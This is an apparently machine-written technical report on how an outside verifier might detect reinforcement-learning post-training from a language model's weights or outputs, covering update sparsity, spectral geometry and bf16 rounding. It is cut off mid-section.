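# Detecting reinforcement-learning post-training in language model weights and outputs

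## Post-training methods and the evidence a verifier can inspect

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of general text, much of it from the internet. Post-training is everything after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and carries out long tasks. One of several post-training methods is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a little over two years, RL has grown from a finishing step that needed little computing power into a major use of it. Developers rarely publish how much RL they did, or on what. A regulator, auditor or customer who wants to check (a verifier) may have only the finished model to examine.

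That model is a very long list of numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's had about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The intermediate numbers in this computation are called activations. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training changes the weights, which changes the probabilities.

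*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates what post-training changes by comparing two models on the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, gives George W. Bush and then drifts into executive orders, a plant-breeding treaty and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, answers in two sentences and stops. Lambert credits RL from human feedback "and other post-training tools" for the change. Tülu's two sentences don't show how much each tool contributed, which is the problem a verifier faces when trying to detect RL.

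### One training step, method by method

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest method. The developer takes a prompt x and a good response y, which a person or another model wrote, and adjusts the weights so that y becomes more probable. Write π for the model's probabilities and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the response. The quantity to make small is

L = −[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … ]

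with one term per token. A token the model already gave a high probability adds almost nothing; an unlikely one adds a lot, and pulls harder on the weights. Pretraining minimises the same kind of sum over general text. Its average per token is the pretraining loss, a number that matters again below.

In RL the model produces the response itself. Each such attempt is a rollout. Something scores the rollout, and the update raises the probability of whatever scored well. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, write the general objective as

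maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the score, and E is the average over prompts and over the responses the model samples. The second term is a leash. π₀ stands for the checkpoint where RL began, and β sets how costly it is to stray from it. KL divergence measures the straying:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all responses y of  π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the new model gives high probability to tokens the old one gave little. If only two tokens are possible, and the old model splits probability between them 50–50 while the new one splits it 90–10, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so any reported KL figure needs its direction stated.

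Kinds of RL differ mostly in where r comes from. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score is used as r. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes r, for instance by checking a final answer or running unit tests.

A raw score is not much use until there is something to compare it with, since a pass on an easy problem means less than a pass on a hard one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, does without the critic. As SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the model generates several answers to one question, each of them a rollout. With k rollouts and scores r₁ to rₖ, the advantage of rollout i is

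Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … rₖ) / (standard deviation of r₁ … rₖ)

The update raises the probability of each rollout in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. If passes score 1 and fails score 0, and two of eight rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing apart from any KL penalty, so prompts that are far too easy or too hard barely change the weights. But a verifier should not assume that GRPO was used. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs and found that PPO generally performed better at small batch sizes, with GRPO catching up as batches grew.

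Preference optimisation, best known in the form of DPO, skips both the reward model and the sampling. It takes a stored pair of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measuring both against the starting checkpoint. Usage differs on whether this counts as RL. Jiang and colleagues reserve the term for online RL, in which the model samples responses as it trains. That excludes DPO on a fixed file of pairs, although the same survey also refers loosely to DPO's objective as an RL one. The narrower definition suits detection better because fresh sampling is one of the things that might leave a trace.

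Two other methods fall between imitation and RL. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes many responses, a checker or reward model removes the weak ones, and the model is trained on the rest with ordinary SFT. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes the response and learns to match a second model's (the teacher's) probabilities at each token. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which uses this method to train reasoning models, points out that the supervised text therefore changes as the student changes.

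| Method | Who writes the training text | What drives the update |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Every token of the given response |
| RLHF | The model itself | A reward model's score for the whole response |
| Preference optimisation | Anyone; the pairs are usually fixed in advance | Which of two responses won |
| RLVR with GRPO | The model itself | A program's score, relative to the group |
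| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Usually the model itself | Every token of the responses that passed |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | A teacher's probabilities at every token |

SFT, rejection sampling and RL are closely related. Jiang and colleagues repeat a result that makes SFT a special case of RL. The SFT update equals an RL update in which the demonstration gets a reward of 1/π(y | x) and every other response gets zero, so a less likely demonstration has a larger implied reward. Rejection sampling is even closer to RL. For a single prompt with pass-or-fail rewards and no KL penalty, the average RL update points in exactly the same direction as an SFT update on the model's own passing answers. Subtracting the group mean reduces noise without changing that average direction. The two methods diverge only over many steps, because RL keeps drawing new rollouts from the changed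 model while rejection sampling typically keeps training on a stored batch. Any trace of RL that a verifier could find in the weights therefore has to come from who wrote the text, how the scores weighted it, how large the steps were, or how long the process ran, since no arithmetic is unique to RL.

### Why an outsider would want to know

RL's share of training compute used to be small enough to ignore. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put pretraining compute at about 100 times post-training compute for most models before late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. The "about 1 per cent" figure comes from that ratio and is now out of date. The share varied widely even among early reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated the RL stage at about 20 per cent of pretraining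 compute for DeepSeek-R1, under 1 per cent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

Recent figures are much higher, though none measures a leading lab's RL share. According to *Composer*, Cursor's product page for its coding model, 85 per cent of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That figure includes any other training Cursor did, so it is an upper bound on the share for Cursor's own RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the optimal share instead. Its fitted law gives RL about 20 per cent of the budget for a model of 50 million parameters and about 28 per cent at 680 million, and the share rises with total compute. Those models are tiny by commercial standards, and an optimal share doesn't show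 what any company spent. Still, both sources make 1 per cent a poor default for a 2026 model.

Regulatory thresholds count total training compute. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of arithmetic in training) poses systemic risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold regime it reviewed bases duties on training compute and none on inference, the running of the finished model. The simplest way a model trained with RL can stay under such a threshold is that RL adds a lot of capability for the compute it uses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some frontier models, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a threshold at that level could miss capable systems; the company now suggests 10²⁵, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*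 (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. (A reply there observes that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.) The total does not show how much of the compute went to RL.

Another route is to build on someone else's model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters took the open model Qwen3.5-397B and brought it close to recent commercial flagships on the company's own tests. The paper estimates that the final training run cost under $450,000. RL computation is also easy to miscount, even with full records, because much of it goes into generating and scoring rollouts, which looks like ordinary use of a model.

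Measuring pretraining loss instead of compute would make the blind spot worse. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that labs pace themselves partly by that loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve and noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's article, gives examples. Three successive Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied between models, so the gaps are rough. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan worries a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards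 more RL, which has alignment risks of its own. Anyone enforcing such a cap would need some way to tell how much RL developers had done.

### Four questions that need separate answers

"Did they use RL?" is really several questions, and evidence that settles one can leave the others untouched.

Nearly all leading models in 2026 are trained with RL, so a verifier can usually answer whether RL was used at all without measuring anything. The question matters more when a developer claims to have done only SFT, or when one company builds on another's work. Thomson, for example, was built from an instruction-tuned reasoning model, and its developers then added RL of their own, so a trace of RL in the final weights would not establish whose RL it was.

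RLHF mostly shapes a model's manner and judgement, while RLVR builds skill at tasks a program can check. Developers combine the two. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern practice as repeated rounds in which the model generates new responses, a reward model or judge model scores them, and developers update the model with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling. The finished model reflects the combined effects of all those rounds.

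*On which prompts?* This matters to someone who suspects that a developer trained on a public benchmark, or on tasks from a dangerous field.

Compute rules depend on how much RL a model went through, and being confident that it went through some barely helps to establish the amount. Phi-4-reasoning went through about 90 RL steps, with eight rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. It did well on benchmarks, but it had already undergone SFT on another model's reasoning. Epoch AI sensibly concluded that a reasoning model's good scores are weak evidence about the scale of its reasoning training.

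The amount of RL is also likely to be hard to determine in principle, because RL could use much of the compute while supplying little of the information a model learns from. The Oxford initiative estimates that each pretraining token supplies at most about 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits later. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for an entire rollout, which may run to 10,000 tokens or, for long agent tasks, a million. Partial credit would raise that ceiling. The ceiling also doesn't limit how far the weights move, because random variation in the rollouts moves them too. Still, a compute-heavy RL stage may not leave a proportionally large mark.

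### What the verifier can get hold of

A verifier is best placed when it has both the final weights and the base checkpoint, meaning the saved model from which the training stage in question began. Subtracting the base weights from the final weights gives the weight delta, and running both models on the same text gives the KL divergence between them. If the only earlier checkpoint available is the pretrained model, the delta combines the effects of SFT, preference training and RL. Sometimes the identity of the base is also in doubt. In response to outside reports, Moonshot publicly confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

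A verifier who has only the final weights cannot compute a delta, but can still run the model on any input, read its activations and compute exact probabilities for every token. For many downloadable ("open-weight") models, this is all the access a verifier has.

At the next, more limited level of access, a company keeps the weights, but its service returns token probabilities along with the text, perhaps only for the few most likely tokens. A verifier can use these probabilities to measure how concentrated the model's choices are and whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

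Sampled text gives a verifier the least information of the regular channels. A verifier can estimate a token's probability by repeating the same prompt, but if the true probability is 1 per cent, estimating it to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10,000 samples. The text also comes from a whole service, of which the model is one part. Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with its closed rivals, which were accessible "only as served endpoints", and note that they could not rule out that providers were routing requests between models.

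Any of these may also come with visible reasoning, the working that a reasoning model produces before its answer. RLVR acts directly on that working, so the working is an obvious place to look for evidence of it. But a provider can withhold the reasoning or show a summary that another model wrote.

Most leading commercial models can be examined only through their text outputs. Evidence about weights comes overwhelmingly from open models, which lag behind closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. A method that works well on open weights may be unusable on the systems that matter most to regulators or to inspectors under a future AI agreement.

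### When a trait counts as a signature

Suppose a measurement turns up something that RL-trained models tend to have. How much should that move anyone? The standard answer is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(trait | RL was used) / P(trait | RL was not used)

A trait is a signature of RL if RL-trained models show it more often than other models do. The ratio of the two rates measures the strength of the evidence, and multiplying the odds before the measurement by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of RL-trained models show the trait and 30 per cent of others do. The ratio is then 3, and a verifier who started at even odds would end at three to one, or a 75 per cent probability that the model was trained with RL. Two traits with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 9 only if they are independent given the training method, and traits that share a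 cause are not independent.

The denominator needs the most care, because "RL was not used" covers both models that went through SFT on human-written answers and models that went through SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model. If 80 per cent of the second group also show the trait, the ratio against them falls to about 1.1, and the measurement is close to useless for telling them apart from RL-trained models, however well it works against the first group. Variation between repeated runs matters for the same reason. Training twice with the same recipe but different random seeds produces two slightly different models, and if the difference between methods is no larger than the difference between such runs, the ratio is near 1. To show how much RL was used, the trait has to be noticeably more probable after, say, 10²⁵ FLOP of RL than after 10²⁴.

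## The case that RL leaves a distinctive pattern in the weights

In 2025 two research groups computed weight deltas for public models and found that SFT usually changed nearly every stored weight, while RL left a large share of them, often most, unchanged. On the strongest version of this view, the weights that RL does change also follow a pattern, because RL moves a pretrained model in directions that barely disturb its existing structure.

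### Counting the weights that stay put

Update sparsity is the share of stored weights that a training stage left unchanged. For a model with n weights,

update sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / n

Update sparsity is the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. Suppose a model has ten weights and RL changes three of them, from 0.0200 to 0.0201, from −0.00500 to −0.00503, and from 0.001000 to 0.001008. The other seven stay the same, so the update sparsity is 70 per cent. The model itself has not become sparse, since it still has ten ordinary weights. Measuring update sparsity requires the checkpoints from both before and after RL, because the final weights alone don't show which ones changed.

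Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after each post-training stage. In the ten RL-trained models in their main table, between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent in three SFT stages (for Tülu 3 at two sizes, and for a maths model called Eurus 2). The strongest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with GRPO straight from a pretrained model. More than 8,000 steps of training left 86.0 per cent of its weights unchanged, which is hard to attribute to a short run.

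"RL" is a broad term in that table. Only four of the ten models learned from responses they sampled during training, and their sparsity ranges from 68.5 to 86.0 per cent. The other six used DPO or a related method, and every figure above 86.0 comes from that group. So even if the figures are taken at face value, high sparsity does not separate RL from preference optimisation.

The unchanged weights do not sit in a few layers that training skipped. Nearly every matrix in the network had a similar share of changed weights, the exception being the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed at all. The updates were also close to full rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent patterns it takes to build it: if every row of an update were a multiple of one row, the rank would be one. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average was above 99 per cent of the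 maximum. (Rank counts faint patterns equally with strong ones, so a few patterns could still account for most of an update's size.)

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights mattered. They returned to the starting checkpoint and trained again with the same data and settings, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The second model matched the first to within 0.00001 on 90.5 per cent of weights with PRIME, an RL algorithm that also learns to score intermediate steps, and on 94.0 per cent with DPO. Test scores rose slightly from the first model to the second, from 69.8 to 72.2 with PRIME and from 40.3 to 41.9 with DPO.

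Much of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights were bound to match. If about 77 per cent of the weights were frozen, as the sparsity of the public PRIME model suggests, only about 59 per cent of the trainable weights matched. The weights that changed also don't seem to be the only ones that would have worked. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) reports that training a small Qwen model with RL on just 0.1 per cent of its weights, chosen before training began, produced 85 per cent of the usual improvement.

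Runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in random seed, each changed 36.7 per cent of the weights, and about 60 per cent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 per cent expected by chance. When seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59.1 per cent of the weights changed in a DPO run also changed in the PRIME model, compared with 23.0 per cent expected by chance. The base model evidently has a large influence on which weights change. But about 40 per cent of the changed weights differed when only the seed did, so a verifier can't draw up a fixed list of "RL weights" to look for.

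The finding in the same paper that most complicates detection is that ordinary SFT can also leave most weights unchanged. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own filtered answers, left 91.2 per cent of weights unchanged in one experiment and 69.4 per cent in an iterated version. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7 per cent unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that sparsity comes mainly from training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Removing the explicit KL penalty lowered sparsity only from 69.8 to 68.8 per cent. Consistent with their conclusion, *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found 64 to 83 per cent of weights unchanged in seven models trained with on-policy distillation or close variants.

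### A measure that fits the number format

The figures so far depend on a tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which is too loose for small weights. Developers commonly store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values is wider for larger values. The gap is about 0.00012 near 0.02 but only about 0.0000076 near 0.001, which is below the tolerance. In the ten-weight example, the move from 0.001000 to 0.001008 is one such gap, so it counts as no change and the sparsity comes out at 80 per cent instead of 70.

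Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. A weight w that becomes w′ counts as unchanged only if

|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|)

Two different bf16 values always differ by more than about 0.39 per cent of the larger one, so a pair passes this test only if the stored values are identical. For weights already stored in bf16, a fixed tolerance can only overstate sparsity. It can understate sparsity when the values being compared are held at higher precision. For example, 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than 0.00001, yet both become 1024 in bf16.

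A fixed tolerance can greatly overstate the share of weights that training left unchanged. Yu and colleagues used one and found 77.9 per cent of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model trained with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues found 53.8 per cent for the same model. In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues report that tightening the tolerance to 0.00000001 lowered the unchanged share from 80.8 to 52.5 per cent in one PPO model and from 96.0 to 71.8 per cent in one preference-trained model, although the share hardly moved in DeepSeek's GRPO-trained maths model. The appendix does not include R1-Zero, so its figure of 86 per cent could also be too high.

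With the corrected measure, Zhu and colleagues found that 12 RL-trained models left between 36 and 92 per cent of their weights unchanged, and three SFT models between 0.6 and 18.8 per cent. The two groups still don't overlap, but the gap is much narrower than in the earlier figures. The two lowest RL results, 38.4 and 36.3 per cent, belong to versions of ProRL, a project that ran RL for unusually long. The share of unchanged weights also falls across PRIME's intermediate checkpoints, before levelling off at around 80 per cent.

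Three SFT models are too few to set a reliable threshold. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of SFT models above 19 per cent could be as high as 63 per cent, because at that rate three models would still all fall below the line about one time in twenty. The table therefore safely supports a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a public SFT maths model that does cross the line, with 60.4 per cent of its weights unchanged, and an RL-trained one with 46.5 per cent, both measured with the fixed tolerance.

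### Principal directions

A count of changed weights doesn't show what the changes do. For that, Zhu and colleagues turned to singular value decomposition, a way of splitting any matrix into simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each layer of a language model multiplies its activations by weight matrices. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of terms, each of which maps one input pattern v to one output pattern u with a strength σ, called the singular value. The v patterns are all at right angles to one another, as are the u patterns, and by convention the strongest term comes first. The directions with the largest singular values, called the principal directions, account for most of what the matrix does. The full list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

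Training can therefore change a matrix's strengths, which is spectral drift, or turn its directions, which is subspace rotation. Take a matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1). Adding 0.1 to the 10 raises the largest singular value to 10.1 and leaves the directions unchanged. Adding 0.1 to the 0 in the first row instead raises that value only to about 10.0005 but turns its input direction by 0.6 degrees. A large matrix has far more room for rotation than for spectral drift. For example, a square matrix with 4,096 rows has 4,096 singular values but nearly 16.8 million entries.

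### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Three-Gate Theory, in which three gates limit an RL update in sequence. The first limits how far the update can go, the second limits its direction, and the third limits how much of it remains once the weights are stored.

The first gate is the KL anchor. Start with the usual RL objective, reward minus a KL penalty of weight β. If the model could adopt any probabilities at all, the best choice would be to multiply each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescale. With β = 1 and two equally likely responses that score 1 and 0, the ideal new split is 73–27. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small enough RL step moves the model no further, in KL divergence, than the distance to this ideal (up to a correction that vanishes for tiny steps). They then turn the limit on KL into a limit on the weights. For a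 small change Δ,

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's probabilities respond to movement in each direction. If that response is at least μ in every direction the update uses, and the step's KL is at most K, then

size of Δ ≤ √(2K/μ)

up to the same sort of correction. Cutting the allowed KL a hundredfold cuts the allowed movement tenfold. The limit doesn't need an explicit KL penalty, because PPO and its relatives also clip each update, removing the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio. That fits the finding that dropping the penalty barely affected sparsity. But the proof covers one step, and a training run has hundreds or thousands. It also fails for any direction with no effect on the model's outputs, where μ is zero and the weights are free to wander.

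The next part of the argument concerns model geometry. A pretrained model is very sensitive to weight changes in some directions and barely sensitive in others, so an update can go further in the insensitive directions under the same KL limit. Zhu and colleagues argue that the principal directions are the sensitive ones, so the KL limit steers RL away from them. They support this with standard theorems showing that no singular value can change by more than the size of the update, and that the sine of a subspace's rotation can't exceed that size divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values. These bounds are correct and explain why small updates preserve structure, but they hold for any small update, including one from gentle SFT. Experiments are therefore needed to show that RL itself favours some directions over others.

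Zhang and colleagues' later account sits a little awkwardly with this one. They also use Fisher information, but weight by weight, and derive a limit on the average gradient gᵢ (the push that training gives to weight i):

|gᵢ| ≤ (strength of the training signal) × √Fᵢ

On Zhang and colleagues' account, the sensitive weights are the ones that can get large gradients. In their small Qwen model, the 1 per cent of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47 per cent of the 1 per cent with the largest gradients. The two results may be compatible, since a large gradient needn't produce a large step. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) explains that AdamW, the optimiser Zhu and colleagues used, enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients have been small and shrinks the others. On both accounts, the starting model largely determines where updates go. Zhang and colleagues' account also suggests why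 SFT might differ, since the signal term for SFT becomes very large when the model would rarely have written the demonstration itself.

The last gate is precision. A stored bf16 weight changes only if the update exceeds about half the gap to the next value, so small updates are lost, and large weights need larger updates to change. Zhu and colleagues regard visible sparsity as a surface effect of this rounding. When they raised the learning rate, which scales every step, the sparsity largely vanished. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies learning rate as the main control on sparsity, an argument the next section discusses. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain why the visible changes keep occurring in the same places. The case for a signature must therefore rest mostly on the geometry gate.

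### Evidence for a pattern beneath the sparsity

Zhu and colleagues found that RL left the spectrum almost identical to the base model's and barely rotated the principal directions, while SFT changed both much more. They saw the same stability in agents trained with RL for web research, software engineering and online shopping. They also saw it in chat models trained with DPO and a related method, so the pattern isn't exclusive to RL.

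Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on Qwen3-8B in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*. In their results below, drift is the change in the spectrum relative to its original size, and the rotation is for one representative layer.

| Training stage | Weights unchanged | Rotation | Spectral drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.1% | above 10° | about 10⁻³ |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6% | about 1° | about 10⁻⁴ |
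| RLVR | 77.2% | below 0.5° | about 10⁻⁵ |

Two other studies seem to contradict this. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined 29 training stages and found the spectrum practically unchanged in every one, whether SFT or RL. The part of the update that rescales singular values did not cleanly separate the two methods. Their similarity scores were all above 0.9999, but a score that high still allows a drift of 1.4 per cent. Shen and colleagues' SFT and RL figures both fall well within that limit, even though they differ by a factor of a hundred. The disagreement over rotation is harder to explain. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that SFT and RL rotated the singular vectors in virtually the same way.

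*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, now joined by Mukherjee, raises a more serious problem for the geometry gate. It compared how much training disturbs the spectrum with the effect of an update in a purely random direction, which is very small, as the count of matrix entries above suggests. RL disturbed the spectrum by 1.02 to 1.35 times the random amount, depending on the type of matrix, so it showed no special tendency to protect the spectrum. The SFT stage before it disturbed the spectrum by 89 to 1,364 times the random amount. On this measure, RL looks much like noise, while SFT leaves a distinctive mark. A verifier could still use that contrast, but a nearly unchanged spectrum is weak evidence of RL, because almost any small update would leave one.

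The positions of the changed weights are better evidence. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest singular terms and labelled the largest entries of the result "principal weights". These stand in for the sensitive directions, which take too much computation to measure directly. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. In Yu and colleagues' version of the test, where chance is 10 per cent, 5.3 per cent of DeepScaleR's changed weights were principal and 29.7 per cent were among the smallest. But rounding would also favour changes to small weights, so these figures can't establish whether anything steered the update. The test also can't show that heavy SFT favours principal weights, because if SFT changes 97 per cent of a matrix, any given tenth of the matrix must contain between about 7 and 10 per cent of the changed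 weights.

In an experiment that bears more directly on steering, Zhu and colleagues ran RL on each half of a model's weights separately, and on all of them together. The average score on four maths benchmarks was 53.8 when only the principal half was trainable, 55.4 when only the other half was, and 57.4 when all the weights were. The gap between the halves is in the predicted direction but not large.

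They also compared five RL models built on one base with different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both changed by the number that at least one changed. In one middle layer, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60 depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Plotted as an image, the shared changes formed stripes along certain rows or columns, and in a separate run the stripes were already visible early in training. But Wu and colleagues found that the updates of two RL models from this same base were nearly at right angles, so knowing which weights one run changed gives almost no information about the direction in which another run changed them.

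The most inventive test is the rotation experiment. In a transformer's attention layers, a value matrix and an output matrix act one after the other. Multiply both by the same rotation R and the rotations cancel:

(W_v R)(W_o R)ᵀ = W_v R Rᵀ W_oᵀ = W_v W_oᵀ

The model still computes exactly what it did before, but the two matrices contain different numbers. Zhu and colleagues changed two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in this way, also reordered the attention heads in one of them, and then ran RL. They compared the positions of the weights that changed with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

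So the footprint depends on how the base model's weights are laid out, as well as on what the model computes and what the RL data contain. Zhu and colleagues take this as strong causal evidence that geometry steers RL, but the evidence is probably weaker than that. A rotation preserves every singular value but changes which individual entries are large and which are small, and rounding depends on that too. Shuffling the heads would break the overlap even if RL kept changing the same heads, so the layer with only the rotation is more informative.

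### What a verifier would compute

A verifier with both checkpoints can make these comparisons without the training data or the developer's help. The verifier converts the two models to the same number format, pairs up their matrices and counts the identical weights. The verifier then measures the size of the whole delta relative to the base weights, the spectral drift and rotation of each matrix, and the share of changes that fall on principal and on small weights. Shen and colleagues computed rotation with high-precision arithmetic on CPUs, because GPUs can give unstable angles for nearly identical matrices. The verifier can also compare the output layers, which turn the last activations into token probabilities, since Wu and colleagues found that SFT changed this layer substantially and RL rarely did.

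The results are harder to interpret because the published comparisons rarely vary only the training method. Shen and colleagues' SFT run used a learning rate ten times that of their RL run, lasted about 5,400 steps compared with 1,000 for RL, used different data and began from a different checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues include a better comparison, in which SFT and RL started from the same Qwen3-14B model and reached similar maths scores. SFT left 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3 per cent, though the two runs may still have differed in learning rate and training length.

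The best evidence that the training signal itself matters may be the comparison between Shen and colleagues' other two runs, on-policy distillation and RL. Both used the same starting checkpoint, prompts and learning rate, but distillation changed about twice as many weights in under a third as many steps. Batch sizes differed, so even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training signal.

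Yu and colleagues' measurements make the role of update size plain. These six stages all belong to one family of 1.5-billion-parameter models, and the unchanged share uses the fixed tolerance:

| Stage | Method | Update size, relative to base | Weights unchanged | Spectral drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original distillation | SFT | 11.9% | 3.1% | 0.030 |
| DeepScaleR as teacher | SFT | 0.83% | 26.6% | 0.00018 |
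| JustRL as teacher | SFT | 0.72% | 29.0% | 0.00014 |
| JustRL | RLVR | 0.50% | 34.7% | 0.0020 |
| DeepScaleR | RLVR | 0.07% | 77.9% | 0.00002 |
| DeepScaleR as teacher | On-policy distillation | 0.05% | 83.0% | 0.00001 |

JustRL's weights moved unusually far for an RL model, and its update looks like one from SFT. Its update is only slightly sparser than that of the SFT model that had it as a teacher, and its spectrum drifted about 14 times as much. Across all 13 stages that Yu and colleagues measured, larger updates were almost always less sparse, whatever the training method. A verifier would therefore need reference models from the same base, trained by known methods, with updates of about the same size. The optimiser should also match, since *Do We Need Adam?* found that plain gradient descent gives much sparser RL updates than AdamW.

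To use any of this evidence, the verifier also needs the checkpoint from just before RL. Suppose the developer of DeepScaleR had released only the original pretrained model and the final one. Qi and colleagues found that RL's rotations were nearly at right angles to those of the preceding SFT, and changes at right angles combine by Pythagoras' theorem. An SFT update of 11.9 per cent followed by an RL update of 0.07 per cent therefore gives a total only about 0.002 per cent larger than the SFT update alone. Since SFT had already changed 97 per cent of the weights, the combined sparsity would be close to 3 per cent with or without RL.

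## The case that step size, number format and self-generated data explain the pattern

Developers tend to run RL with a small learning rate, on weights stored in bf16, using text the model has just written. The rival explanation is that these choices account for the unchanged weights and the reward has little effect. If so, SFT run in the same way would produce the same pattern, and a verifier who counted unchanged weights would mostly learn which settings the developer used.

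The learning rates certainly differ. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) looked up the rates used to train the checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. The median was 0.000005 for the three SFT stages and 0.0000005 for the nine RL and preference-trained models whose developers had published a rate, so the typical SFT run took steps about ten times as large.

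### How bf16 hides a small step

A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its digits. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. If a weight w lies between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ in size, then

gap between neighbouring values = 2ᵉ / 128

A weight w that starts on one of these values rounds back to it unless it changes by more than half a gap, or 2ᵉ/256. Because |w| is between 2ᵉ and twice that, half a gap is between |w|/512 and |w|/256. This gives the rule of thumb that bf16 rounds away any change smaller than roughly |w|/256.

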